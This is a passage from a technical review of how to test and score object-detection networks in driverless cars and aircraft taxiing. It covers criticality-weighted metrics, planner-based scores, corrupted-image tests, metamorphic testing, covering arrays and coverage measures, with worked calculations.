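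The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and must detect a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction uses up 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared uses another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the software examines 12 images. Testers therefore need to measure the chance of failing to confirm a sign within about 1.2 seconds at the chosen settings. They can't calculate this from mAP, or from single-image recall alone, because errors in neighbouring images are related.

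A driverless car has no pilot to keep a perception failure minor. The harm from missing a pedestrian also depends on where it happens, so several groups have tried to account for the consequences in the score.

### Weighting errors by what they could cause

In Gamerdinger and colleagues' safety score, each missed object has a weight equal to its *criticality* times the severity of a possible collision. For vehicles, criticality depends partly on the *time to collision* (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users meet if neither changes course:

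*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

This is almost 1 when a collision is one second away, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and almost 0 at four seconds. The worst miss then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one and the second worst four times as much, so many good detections can't cancel out one dangerous miss.

The choices inside such a formula need scrutiny. A pedestrian has full criticality within a circle whose radius is the distance she could walk in four seconds, or 5.6 metres at 1.4 metres per second. The radius doesn't depend on the car's speed. At 50 km/h the car in the earlier example needs about 21 metres to stop, so by the time she reached full criticality it would be too late to stop before reaching her. Severity is calculated with a model of real pedestrian accidents that uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h the severity is about 0.50 for an eight-year-old and 0.74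 for an 80-year-old, because older people suffer worse injuries. Other things being equal, the detector's penalty for missing the child is a third smaller. The injury model may well be accurate, but accident data can't show whether a safety score should penalise missing a child less.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure an error by the braking it would demand. For a missed object that isn't moving along the road, the necessary deceleration is

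*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For the woman who steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, *a* is 2.7 metres per second every second, which is firm but manageable. If the network goes on missing her until she is 22 metres away, it rises to 5.4. At 12 metres it is about 12, more than the car's brakes can deliver. The metric records the highest value during the miss. The researchers call a miss critical from 4 upwards.

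The score for a false detection is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the detection lasts. One detector reported a nonexistent vehicle about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand was never high, but it added up to a needless speed loss of 26 km/h.

In tests of the method on three detection systems, using nuScenes and a similar public collection, Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds. The weighted results also show a trade-off between phantoms and critical misses, which a single score can conceal. On cars in nuScenes, BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, reported 3,440 phantoms, while two lidar-only systems reported 36,239 and 40,172. But BEVFusion had the most critical misses, with 919 against 696 and 764. Part of the difference may come from the shared confidence threshold of 0.1, which is stricter for some detectors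 than for others.

Most of these critical misses were probably not dangerous. The main version of the method checks for possible collisions along every path the two vehicles could take within limits on acceleration, and it ignores lanes. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter version assumes that both vehicles continue their current motion, which reduces the number of critical misses of cars and trucks on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47. A manufacturer that promised "no more than 50 critical misses" could therefore pass or fail depending on which version it picked. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding failures worth inspecting, not for certification.

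### Asking the planner

Another approach leaves the weighting to the planning software. Testers run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the results. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the best-known version, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). The planner assigns a probability to each place the car might go next, and the metric compares the two sets of probabilities:

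*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

where *p* comes from the true objects and *q* from the detected ones. Suppose that with the true objects the planner gives 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. A detector that misses the woman in the lane reverses these figures, and *D* is about 1.76. A detector that misses the man on the far pavement changes them to 88% and 12%, and *D* is about 0.002. In the 2020 experiments, people without special training agreed with PKL significantly more often than with standard detection scores.

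However, a changed plan isn't always worse. If a phantom object makes the car pass a parked van slightly earlier or later, *D* may be large even though nobody is at risk. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises PKL for this reason, arguing that it doesn't account for the context of the scene and mismeasures the real consequences of errors in many common situations.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether any of these scores predict how well a car drives. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They put each detector into the same simulated car, with the same planner, and drove it along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. Then they calculated each score's correlation with the number of collisions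 and with an overall driving score that also rewards finishing the route. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Score on detections | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
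| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, and it matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of their overlap. Ordinary average precision did almost as well. The scores based on the planner did worse, even though they used the same planner as the simulated car. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955. It also lowered average precision's correlation with the driving score, because this weighting favoured cautious cars that finished less of the route.

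These results are useful to developers because the scores took about four minutes to calculate, while the simulated drives took three days per detector. They support using mAP to discard poor detectors early. They give weaker support for using it to choose between two good ones, because half of the 16 detectors had received only half of their training, and detectors that differ a lot are easier to rank. With 16 data points, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97. Schreier and colleagues also caution that another planner might rely on different details. A correlation across detectors also does not measure the level of risk, so the detector with the best score could still cause too many collisions.

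### Rain, glare and blur

Testers can measure the effect of bad conditions by altering images that are already labelled. In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four traffic-light detectors this way on two datasets. They added rain, snow, fog, lens flare or motion blur, or changed the exposure. They also edited the traffic lights, for example by turning a red light green or adding a second set. On average, mAP was 39.8% lower on the altered images.

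Retraining with similar alterations raised mAP on the altered images by 67.5%. If both percentages are relative, this gain almost exactly offsets the earlier drop (0.602 × 1.675 ≈ 1.01). The detectors had learned to handle this software's rain but, as with Hawkins's artificial rain, only tests on real images would show whether that helps on the road. People who inspected the images judged 27.9% of them unnatural, but Lu and colleagues report that removing those made little difference to the detectors' performance.

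The size of the drop depends on how strongly the testers alter the images. Lu and colleagues used one fixed setting for fog and one for snow, which can show that a detector is fragile but not where it starts to fail. Hawkins tested a series of haze levels, which did show where failure began.

### Groups with few examples

An average over classes can hide large differences between them. In Kaul and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion detected 60% of the labelled cars in nuScenes but only 43% of the trucks. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 56% and 30%. Those differences are visible because trucks have their own label and appear often.

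Children are harder to test. nuScenes has 2,066 boxes around children, but each child in view is labeled twice per second, so one child produces many boxes. If each child stays in view for ten seconds, the boxes represent about 100 children, and a test set with a fifth of the data contains about 20. If a detector finds all 20, the zero-failure calculation shows, at 95% confidence, only that its miss rate is below 14%. Under the same assumption, the 503 boxes around wheelchair users represent about 25 people, with five in the test set. Finding all five would show only that the miss rate is below 45%.

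Comparing groups fairly is also difficult. A 1.1-metre child 40 metres away is as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 62 metres away. Comparing children and adults of equal height in the image can show whether the network has a problem with children's proportions or clothing. But the car needs the same distance to stop for both, so a safety requirement should compare them at equal distances on the road, where children are at a disadvantage because they appear smaller.

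### Unfamiliar objects

No test set covers every situation a car might meet, so some developers add a monitor that rejects *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The simplest monitor rejects an image if the network's highest confidence score is too low. Developers test a monitor by running it on familiar and unfamiliar images, then counting how many familiar ones it rejects and how many unfamiliar ones it accepts.

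Henriksson, Berger and colleagues compared this monitor with two more elaborate ones in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022). They trained four networks on a set of small photographs in ten classes. For unfamiliar images, they used 10,000 photographs from another collection, 10,000 pictures of house numbers and 10,000 images of random noise. They set each monitor to reject 95% of the unfamiliar images and counted how many familiar ones it also rejected.

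With the other photographs, the monitors rejected 46% to 72% of the familiar images. House numbers were easier, with 10% to 67% rejected. Random noise should be the easiest, and for one network a monitor rejected only 3% of the familiar images. For VGG16, an older network, all three monitors had to reject at least 97% of the familiar images because they gave most of the noise higher familiarity scores than the real photographs.

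A car with such a monitor would reject about half of its ordinary frames, and so would keep slowing down or asking for help. A looser setting would reject fewer ordinary frames but miss more unfamiliar objects. These older results come from small photographs with one main subject each, so the percentages don't carry over to current cars. Detection may be harder on the road in one respect, because an unfamiliar object there is usually a small patch in an otherwise ordinary scene. The noise result also shows that testers can't assume a monitor that detects one kind of unfamiliar image will detect another, even one that looks much stranger to a person.

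### If people can still see it

All the tests so far need someone to decide how much fog, blur or darkness a detector should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases that decision on human perception. If a change to an image doesn't affect what people recognise, it shouldn't affect what the network recognises either.

To compare different kinds of damage on a common scale, the researchers defined *visual change* as 1 minus a standard index of how much of the original image's information survives. Changes that nobody can see score 0, and a value near 1 means that very little survives. About 2,000 people, recruited online, then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". The photographs covered eight alterations, including frost, blur, brightness, contrast and random noise. Each alteration had 1,000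 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image, for 80,000 answers in all.

For each alteration, the researchers sorted the pairs of original and altered images by visual change and found the level at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. With frost, people's accuracy held steady up to a visual change of 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. The researchers therefore require the network to be as accurate on frosted images as on clear ones up to 0.84. Up to 0.91, they require it to give the same answer for the frosted image as for the original about as reliably as it does when the change is barely visible, which can be checked without labels.

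None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but the test was too small to give even a good network much chance of passing. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, was 0.45 percentage points lower on noisy images than on clear ones, with an uncertainty of 0.61 points. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 times its uncertainty had to be zero or less. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 would have had to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clear ones, which was impossible because it already scored 99.5% on the clear ones. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty and therefore the margin needed to pass.

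The measured differences are more informative than the pass or fail result. Networks trained on ordinary photographs lost 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points within the range that people tolerate, while those trained on very small photographs lost 0.8 to 8 points. The method also revealed weaknesses that accuracy on a standard set of damaged images had not. One network ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency, with its answer unchanged on only 93.7% of them.

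This kind of oracle could supply the comparison with human drivers that is missing from Hawkins's fog test. It could also help with the sleeve behind the parked van. Testers could show the frames to people and require the network to report a person wherever, say, four out of five viewers do. The manufacturer would still have to choose that threshold, but could defend it more easily than one based on the percentage of the body that is visible.

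Extending the method to road scenes would take a lot of work. Hu and colleagues point out that each limit holds only for one task, one kind of image and one kind of alteration. The limit for frost, for example, was 0.84 with ordinary photographs and 0.61 with the very small ones. Deciding whether a photograph contains a car is also much easier than finding every pedestrian in a street. The researchers left object detection for later experiments.

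If viewers can't make out a man in dark clothes on an unlit road, the requirement allows the network to miss him too. Drivers do hit such people, and a car with lidar should do better. The viewers also see each image for only a fifth of a second, while a real driver can look again. The human limit is therefore a reasonable minimum for a camera, but a manufacturer that treated it as sufficient would give up one of the main advantages of other sensors.

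### A change that should not matter

*Metamorphic testing* needs neither labels nor viewers. Testers alter an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then check whether the network's output changes accordingly. *MarMot* (2023) describes a *metamorphic relation* as a pair of relations, one between two inputs (the second image is a slightly brighter copy of the first) and one between their outputs (they should be almost the same). Lu and colleagues' example, in which a red light turns green, is a variant where the output has to change with the image.

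An early application to object detectors came from Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*. The tool pastes an extra object into a photograph, away from everything already there. If *i* is the original, *i*′ the altered image and *D* the detector's output, the relation is

*D*(*i*′) without the new object = *D*(*i*)

One tool tests object detectors by adding an object to a photograph and checking whether the detector still reports what was already there. In one street scene, a detector stopped reporting a cyclist and several cars after the tool added a vehicle, though their part of the image hadn't changed. From 292,206 images, the tool found 38,345 errors, or about one for every eight images, in eight detectors that included commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. This isn't an error rate for ordinary photographs, because the tool placed new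 objects where they were likely to cause errors, and the detectors are now old.

Testers have to decide how closely the two outputs must match. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which applies the idea to cars that share lidar data, warns that requiring strict equality produces many false alarms because boxes shift slightly from one run to the next. Wang allows for this by treating the first output as the label and requiring an mAP of 100% on the second, so a box may move as long as it still overlaps the first one enough. *DeepTest* (2017), which checked steering angles, lets testers loosen the tolerance to reduce false alarms, at the risk of missing real errors.

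A violation of a metamorphic relation isn't always a failure that matters. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations and applies them to complete driving models. It treats every violation as a sign of unsafe driving, so three experts checked whether each relation matched its traffic rule, and a second study compared the violations with what people perceived as unsafe. Detection may be easier to check than driving, because it is simpler to tell whether a cyclist is still in the picture than whether a car slowed down enough. An engineer would still have to inspect the flagged images before calling them failures.

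Some false alarms occur because the detector's output on the original photograph, which serves as the reference, is wrong. If the detector reports a nonexistent cyclist in the original and correctly drops it after the change, the relation counts this as an error. Labels would prevent this mistake, but they can also be wrong. If one pedestrian label in 1,000 is actually on a post, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 would appear to miss about 11 in 10,000, and ten of those would be posts. When miss rates are very low, testers can spend more effort checking the labels than testing the detector.

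The opposite case, in which a detector satisfies the relation but is wrong, is more dangerous. A detector that misses a wheelchair user in the original photograph, and again in a brighter copy, in fog and next to a pasted car, satisfies the relation every time. *MarMot* makes the general point that satisfying a relation doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

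## Tests chosen from knowledge of the road: which situations to cover

Testers will discover that a detector misses wheelchair users only if the test includes wheelchair users. *Domain-aware testing* means choosing and judging tests by knowledge of roads, road users, sensors and driving, rather than by random sampling or the network's internals. Engineers who work this way hope to find dangerous failures with thousands of images instead of billions of miles. Their success depends on how good their list of situations is and whether tests that cover more of the list find more failures.

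### From a description of the road to a set of tests

The work starts with a description of the ODD. Hawkins's stop-sign example follows ISO 34503, a standard for writing such descriptions. Some engineers also write an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary that records how things relate. It might specify that a wheelchair user is a pedestrian, that pedestrians can be on the pavement or in the carriageway, and that heavy rain makes the road wet. Software can then list scenes and reject any with a dry road in heavy rain. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on finding dangerous scenarios and knew of no method that defines an ODD completely.

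Engineers then make each description precise enough to test. *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance* (Zhu, Tran and colleagues) describes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a wheelchair user crosses in the rain". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a crossing speed of 0.5 to 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range, so testers can run it.

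Engineers also need a list of things that might disturb the sensors or the network. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology present CV-HAZOP, a checklist of this kind for computer vision. In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, a team applies words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each part of a process and asks what could go wrong. For the light in a street scene, "more" could mean glare and "less" a broken street lamp. The checklist has over 1,000 entries, according to *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, and engineers can use it to find gaps in an existing dataset or to plan a new one. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) take inspiration from software tests that target particular kinds of defect.

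The engineers combine the factors, remove impossible combinations and decide which of the rest to test most. They then look for matching recordings, stage the scenes or create synthetic images. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, for example, propose using requirements to guide the creation of synthetic images that fill gaps in a dataset. When a test reveals a new cause of failure, the engineers add it to the list of factors and repeat the process.

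### More combinations than images

Even a short list of conditions produces many combinations. The stop-sign example has six conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four values each and the others have three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, one image of every combination for every class would take 74,304 images, more than the roughly 52,000 the developers have.

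Hawkins asks only for each "viable" combination. If engineers decide that the sun can't cause glare in the thickest fog, they can remove 324 of the 1,728 combinations. Covering the remaining 1,404 with one image for each of 43 classes would still take 60,372 images. If engineers merged rare classes, 52,000 images would be enough only if no more than 37 classes remained. Even then, almost every image would have to show a different pairing of class and conditions, whereas most recorded images show ordinary weather.

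One image per combination would also be weak evidence. By the zero-failure rule, it takes about 300 images without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that the network misses fewer than 1% of signs in one combination. Testing all 74,304 combinations this way would take about 22 million images.

Engineers can set the more modest goal of showing every *pair* of values together in at least one image. Each class then needs at least 16 images, because rain and fog have 16 pairs of values and an image can show only one of them. The six conditions have 183 pairs in total, but each image covers 15 at once. Covering every triple takes at least 64 images per class, because rain, fog and glare alone have 64 combinations. For 43 classes, the minimum is 688 images for pairs and 2,752 for triples. The true numbers may be slightly higher, since the same images have to cover all six conditions.

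### Covering arrays and the failures they miss

A set of tests in which every combination of any *t* factors appears at least once is called a *covering array* of strength *t*. This one has strength 2 and covers three conditions with two values each:

| Image | Rain | Light | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Day | Fully visible |
| 2 | No | Night | Half hidden |
| 3 | Yes | Day | Half hidden |
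| 4 | Yes | Night | Fully visible |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations, so these four images cover every pair of conditions that all eight would. But none of them shows a half-hidden sign on a rainy night, so a network that fails only in that situation will pass all four tests.

The gap is wider in the full example. Fog, ambient light and obscuration have 36 combinations, so a set of 16 images can include at most 16 of them. A set that covers only pairs may therefore leave out the partly hidden sign in fog and low light that Hawkins's experts asked for.

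The case for testing only pairs or triples of factors comes from ordinary software. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues cite studies of software for spacecraft and medical devices in which many errors depended on only one or two factors. This may not hold for neural networks. Fog, darkness and a partial view each remove some information from an image, and a network may cope with any two but fail with all three.

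Engineers can choose a higher strength, but the number of tests rises steeply. For ten factors, Gladisch and colleagues needed 21 tests to cover every pair, 73 for every triple, 544 for every set of five and 4,393 for every set of eight. Engineers can also shorten the list of factors first. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes work on a lane detector in which researchers compared and ranked the factors using the analytic hierarchy process, then combined only the most important ones.

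A covering array of any strength leaves out factors that nobody listed. It also doesn't account for how common each combination is, so the share of tests that a network fails is not its failure rate on the road.

### Combinatorial tests of images and cars

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch started with a child crossing a junction in front of a car. An expert described the scene with ten factors, including the time of day, the road surface and the contrast between the child and the background, which gave 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet or icy roads always produce reflections cut the number to 9,216. A set of 21 tests covered all 321 pairs of values. Bosch's eight existing scenarios covered 175 of these pairs, or about 54.5%, and 15 more tests covered the rest.

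The researchers then picked tests at random from the same list. Twenty-one random tests typically missed about 28 pairs, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually missed none. Systematic selection therefore needed about a fifth as many tests to cover every pair. The difference is probably larger on real roads, because test drivers meet icy roads much less often than dry ones, while random selection from a list can pick both about equally often.

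A model of roads and lanes had 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, but 420 tests covered every pair of factor values. The researchers then added road friction, with four levels. They assumed that all 420 existing tests had used normal friction, and needed only 63 more. Adding a factor with few extra tests is useful because the list of factors grows with every failure.

They also measured coverage in two public datasets, where the factors were whether each kind of labelled object appeared in an image. The 2,307 training images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, covered 89.8% of the pairs. The 464 validation images covered 82.9% and included no tunnels. The 10,557 labelled images in A2D2 covered 96.4%. Some gaps are harmless because they involve labels that have the same value in every image. The experiments measured only coverage, and the researchers didn't run a detector on the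 images to see whether better coverage exposed more failures.

In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) use simulated driving to look for failures. They write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. For example, the perception software might have to classify a road user correctly within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. A program can check each run against the requirement and calculate how close the car came to breaking it, and the testers use that result to decide where to search next.

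*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), an earlier version of the work, compared three ways of choosing tests. In the simulated street, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, walks most of the way across and turns back. Sixteen factors describe the scene, including the colours and models of the cars, the pedestrian's clothes and speed, and fog. These can be combined in about 31 billion ways, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values.

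Each of the three methods ran 20 trials of 200 simulations. The goal was to find runs on the border between a collision and a near miss, because the car's simple control software made ordinary collisions easy to find. The first method chose every test at random. The second ran the 47 covering tests, took the most promising ones and randomly varied the positions and speeds in them. The third did the same but used an optimisation program to vary the positions and speeds. On average, the optimisation method came closest to the border and the purely random tests were furthest from it. In one example, the detector failed to report a white car ahead, but the test car steered around it. With different positions and speeds but the same colours and models, a similar missed detection ended in a rear-end crash.

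The experiment is encouraging, but it used a single street and a car with only a camera. Part of the improvement may also come from returning to promising tests, which the purely random method never did, rather than from covering every pair. *ComOpT* (2021) applied covering arrays to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and found simulated situations in which Apollo hit crossing pedestrians or couldn't make a simple right turn. This shows that the approach works on a complete driving system, but not how many of the same failures random tests would have found.

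### Scene graphs

A list of conditions can record that an image contains a woman and a van, but it usually omits that she is behind the van. A *scene graph* includes such relationships. Each object is a point, and a labelled line between two points shows how the objects relate, such as "woman, behind, van" or "van, beside, car's lane". Testers can group images with the same graph and count the different arrangements in a dataset.

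*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on camera-based cars in simulation. Its graphs separated the classes of input that caused failures better than existing techniques did. Engineers can also read the graphs to see which arrangements a dataset lacks. The researchers found both potential and shortcomings when they applied the method to public datasets.

For recorded images, another program usually has to build the graph. If it overlooks a wheelchair user, the scene will count as an empty crossing, and the coverage figure will be wrong for the same people the detector is likely to miss. Woodlief acknowledges in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* that current perception components produce inaccurate or incomplete descriptions.

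The number of graphs also grows quickly. Five different road users, each in one of nine positions around the car, have 59,049 arrangements, even without counting differences in weather. Leaving clothing and light out of the graph avoids some of this growth, but then a dark coat against low sun and a yellow jacket at noon get the same graph. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies graphs to simulated and recorded traffic, and notes that engineers still usually measure coverage one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three.

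### Coverage of what?

Any coverage percentage depends on the list of situations used to calculate it. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain (ODD), but nobody can count all of those. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) uses a measure engineers can calculate, the share of scenario classes in their own model that appear in the recordings. If the model has no class for wheelchair users, test drives can reach 100% coverage without encountering any.

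*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated* (2024) counts the scenario categories in a database and measures how much of the recorded time and how many of the recorded road users they account for. If 20 hours of a 1,000-hour recording fit no category, engineers can watch those 20 hours to find out which categories are missing. This method can't find situations that never occurred during the recording.

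A category can also be too broad. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that one scenario can include many different situations. "Pedestrian crosses at night" covers both a man under a street lamp and a child between two parked lorries, and engineers learn little about one case by testing the other.

### More tests where the risk is higher

Engineers cannot test every situation, so they have to decide how to divide the tests among situations. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. The method breaks down the acceptable risk into performance targets for individual learned components and splits the ODD into small areas, together called a μODD. Riskier areas get more tests. The method also relates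 the amount of coverage and the confidence in the results to safety integrity levels.

A simplified calculation shows what such a division can gain. Let *w* be an area's share of the risk if the network misses people equally often everywhere, and let *n* be the number of tests there, all without a miss. By the zero-failure rule, the upper limit on the risk-weighted miss rate is approximately

Σ *wᵢ* × 3/*nᵢ*

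For a fixed total number of tests, this is lowest when each *nᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *wᵢ*.

In a set of 11,000 test crossings, a pedestrian in a dark coat against low sun might account for 1% of the risk. If the testers give that case 1% of the tests, or 110, the limit is about 5.5 misses in 10,000. If they give it 1,000 tests and everything else 10,000, the limit falls by 40%, to about 3.3 in 10,000, with the same total number of tests.

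The weights are the weak point, as they are in importance sampling. If the dark coat actually accounts for 5% of the risk, the limit is 4.4 in 10,000, not 3.3. Nobody has a defensible weight for carnival costumes. Engineers can still judge that costumes deserve 500 tests, and those tests may well find failures, but they can't use the results to calculate the overall miss rate. The Fraunhofer proposal therefore helps most with rare situations whose frequency can be measured.

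### Putting failures back into the list

Engineers can't repair a network by editing the line of code that caused an error, so the last step of the procedure needs its own method. Zhu and colleagues compare theirs to medical treatment. Engineers inspect images on which the network failed and look for a scenario it may handle poorly, such as rain. They diagnose the weakness by testing the network on more images of that scenario. To treat it, they retrain the network from its existing weights on images of the weak scenario and a random sample of the original training data. Including the old data makes the network less likely to forget what it had learned. Finally, they test the network on the treated scenario and the others to check for side effects.

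The diagnosis needs to be tested on new images. If an engineer notices rain in four of ten failures, those ten images can't also be used to confirm that rain is the cause, because the engineer picked rain after looking at them. Zhu and colleagues used the method on the perception system of a self-driving racing car and report that it improved the network's performance with much less effort than training it from scratch. A racetrack is an easy place to start because it has few kinds of object and no public traffic.

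Software can help identify situations that a network may handle badly. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses large pretrained models to tag images with attributes, then searches for combinations of attributes where a network makes unusually many errors. The method includes a correction for wrong tags. People still have to choose the attributes.

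### Coverage inside the network

Another approach measures coverage without a list of road conditions. It is modelled on ordinary software testing, where testers check how much of the program their tests have run. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) explains that ISO 26262 requires tests to execute every statement in components at ASIL A. At ASIL D, it requires a stricter measure called MC/DC, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

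These measures say little about a network, because a photograph of an empty road sends the computer through nearly the same lines of code as one of a crowded crossing. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced *neuron coverage*. A neuron is a unit in the network that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. If *φ*(*x*, *n*) is the output of neuron *n* for image *x*, neuron coverage is the share of neurons for which

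*φ*(*x*, *n*) > *t*

for at least one image in the test set, where *t* is a threshold that the testers choose. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks. Later versions are more detailed. DeepGauge, which *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes, divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Gerasimou and colleagues first identify the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions, then count combinations of their typical output levels.

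Neuron coverage could lead testers to a failure nobody had thought of, but it uses no knowledge of the road. A test set could activate every neuron without showing a wheelchair user, and an image of random noise can raise the score although no car will ever encounter one. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which testing guided by neuron coverage produced unnatural images.

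*CIT4DNN* applies covering arrays to the numbers that an image generator turns into pictures, so it produces varied and rare images without a list of named conditions. An assessor would find these images harder to judge, because the numbers need not correspond to conditions such as fog or clothing. The generator's rare images also may not show situations that are rare on the road.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

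Most of the evidence on neuron coverage is negative. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compares coverage with the share of adversarial images (images altered to make a network fail) in a test set. It finds no moderate or strong positive correlation for five coverage measures. A smaller experiment with a measure based on MC/DC, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, found a correlation of −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that significant correlations between coverage and faults were rare across the networks and datasets it examined.

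Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined an earlier comparison between coverage-guided testing and methods that use the gradient of the loss to find errors. Coverage-guided testing was less effective, but retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-guided testing had found. Neuron coverage may therefore lead testers to some failures that gradient-based methods miss.

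The evidence in favor of coverage is weaker. Gerasimou and colleagues found that their coverage measure was higher for sets with adversarial images than for the original test images. This shows that the measure responds to unusual inputs, but not that a test set with higher coverage would find more of the failures that matter on the road.

Measures based on the car's surroundings do better. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the car could go next, given its speed and direction. Two situations count as different if the obstacles within that region differ, so a lorry far away on a side street makes no difference. In a study with two self-driving systems and two simulators, this coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) also reports a strong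 correlation between its measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage and the number of bugs found in simulated driving.

Such correlations can mislead, because a suite of 1,000 tests will usually cover more and cause more crashes than a suite of 100, even if coverage itself has no effect. The experiment with 200 test sets avoided this problem by keeping every set the same size. The neuron studies count errors on single images, many of them small photographs, while the simulation studies count crashes and bugs in whole driving systems. A fair comparison of the two kinds of coverage would apply both to equally large test sets for the same car.

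On present evidence, knowledge of the road is still the better guide to where failures are. These studies don't show whether higher coverage predicts safer operation, because none of them compared the coverage a manufacturer achieved before release with the crashes its cars had afterwards. Coverage describes the tests and not their results. Two detectors that face the same 21 tests, with every pair covered, have the same coverage even if one misses the child once and the other misses her ten times.

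### What the standards ask for

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to derive tests with a suitable combination of four methods from ISO 26262: analysing the requirements, forming equivalence classes (groups of inputs that the software should treat alike), testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a coverage percentage. The table matches its main demands, and those of ISO 21448, with the methods that help to meet them.

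| Demand | What helps | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Define the input space | Ontologies and structured ODD descriptions | Proof that the description is complete |
| Find triggering conditions | CV-HAZOP, covering arrays, searches for weak combinations | Conditions that nobody suspects |
| Derive tests from requirements | Formal requirements, as in Tuncali and colleagues | Requirements for scenes where the right output is unclear |
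| Form equivalence classes | Levels of rain or fog, scene graphs | Assurance that the network treats a class alike |
| Test boundary values | Guided search, gradually thicker haze | Boundaries for most combinations of conditions |
| Guess likely errors | CV-HAZOP, experts' experience | Weaknesses peculiar to a new network |
| Give each test a pass/fail criterion | Labels, formal requirements | Agreed thresholds for doubtful cases |
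| Test adequately across the input space | Covering arrays, scene-graph coverage | An agreed strength or percentage |
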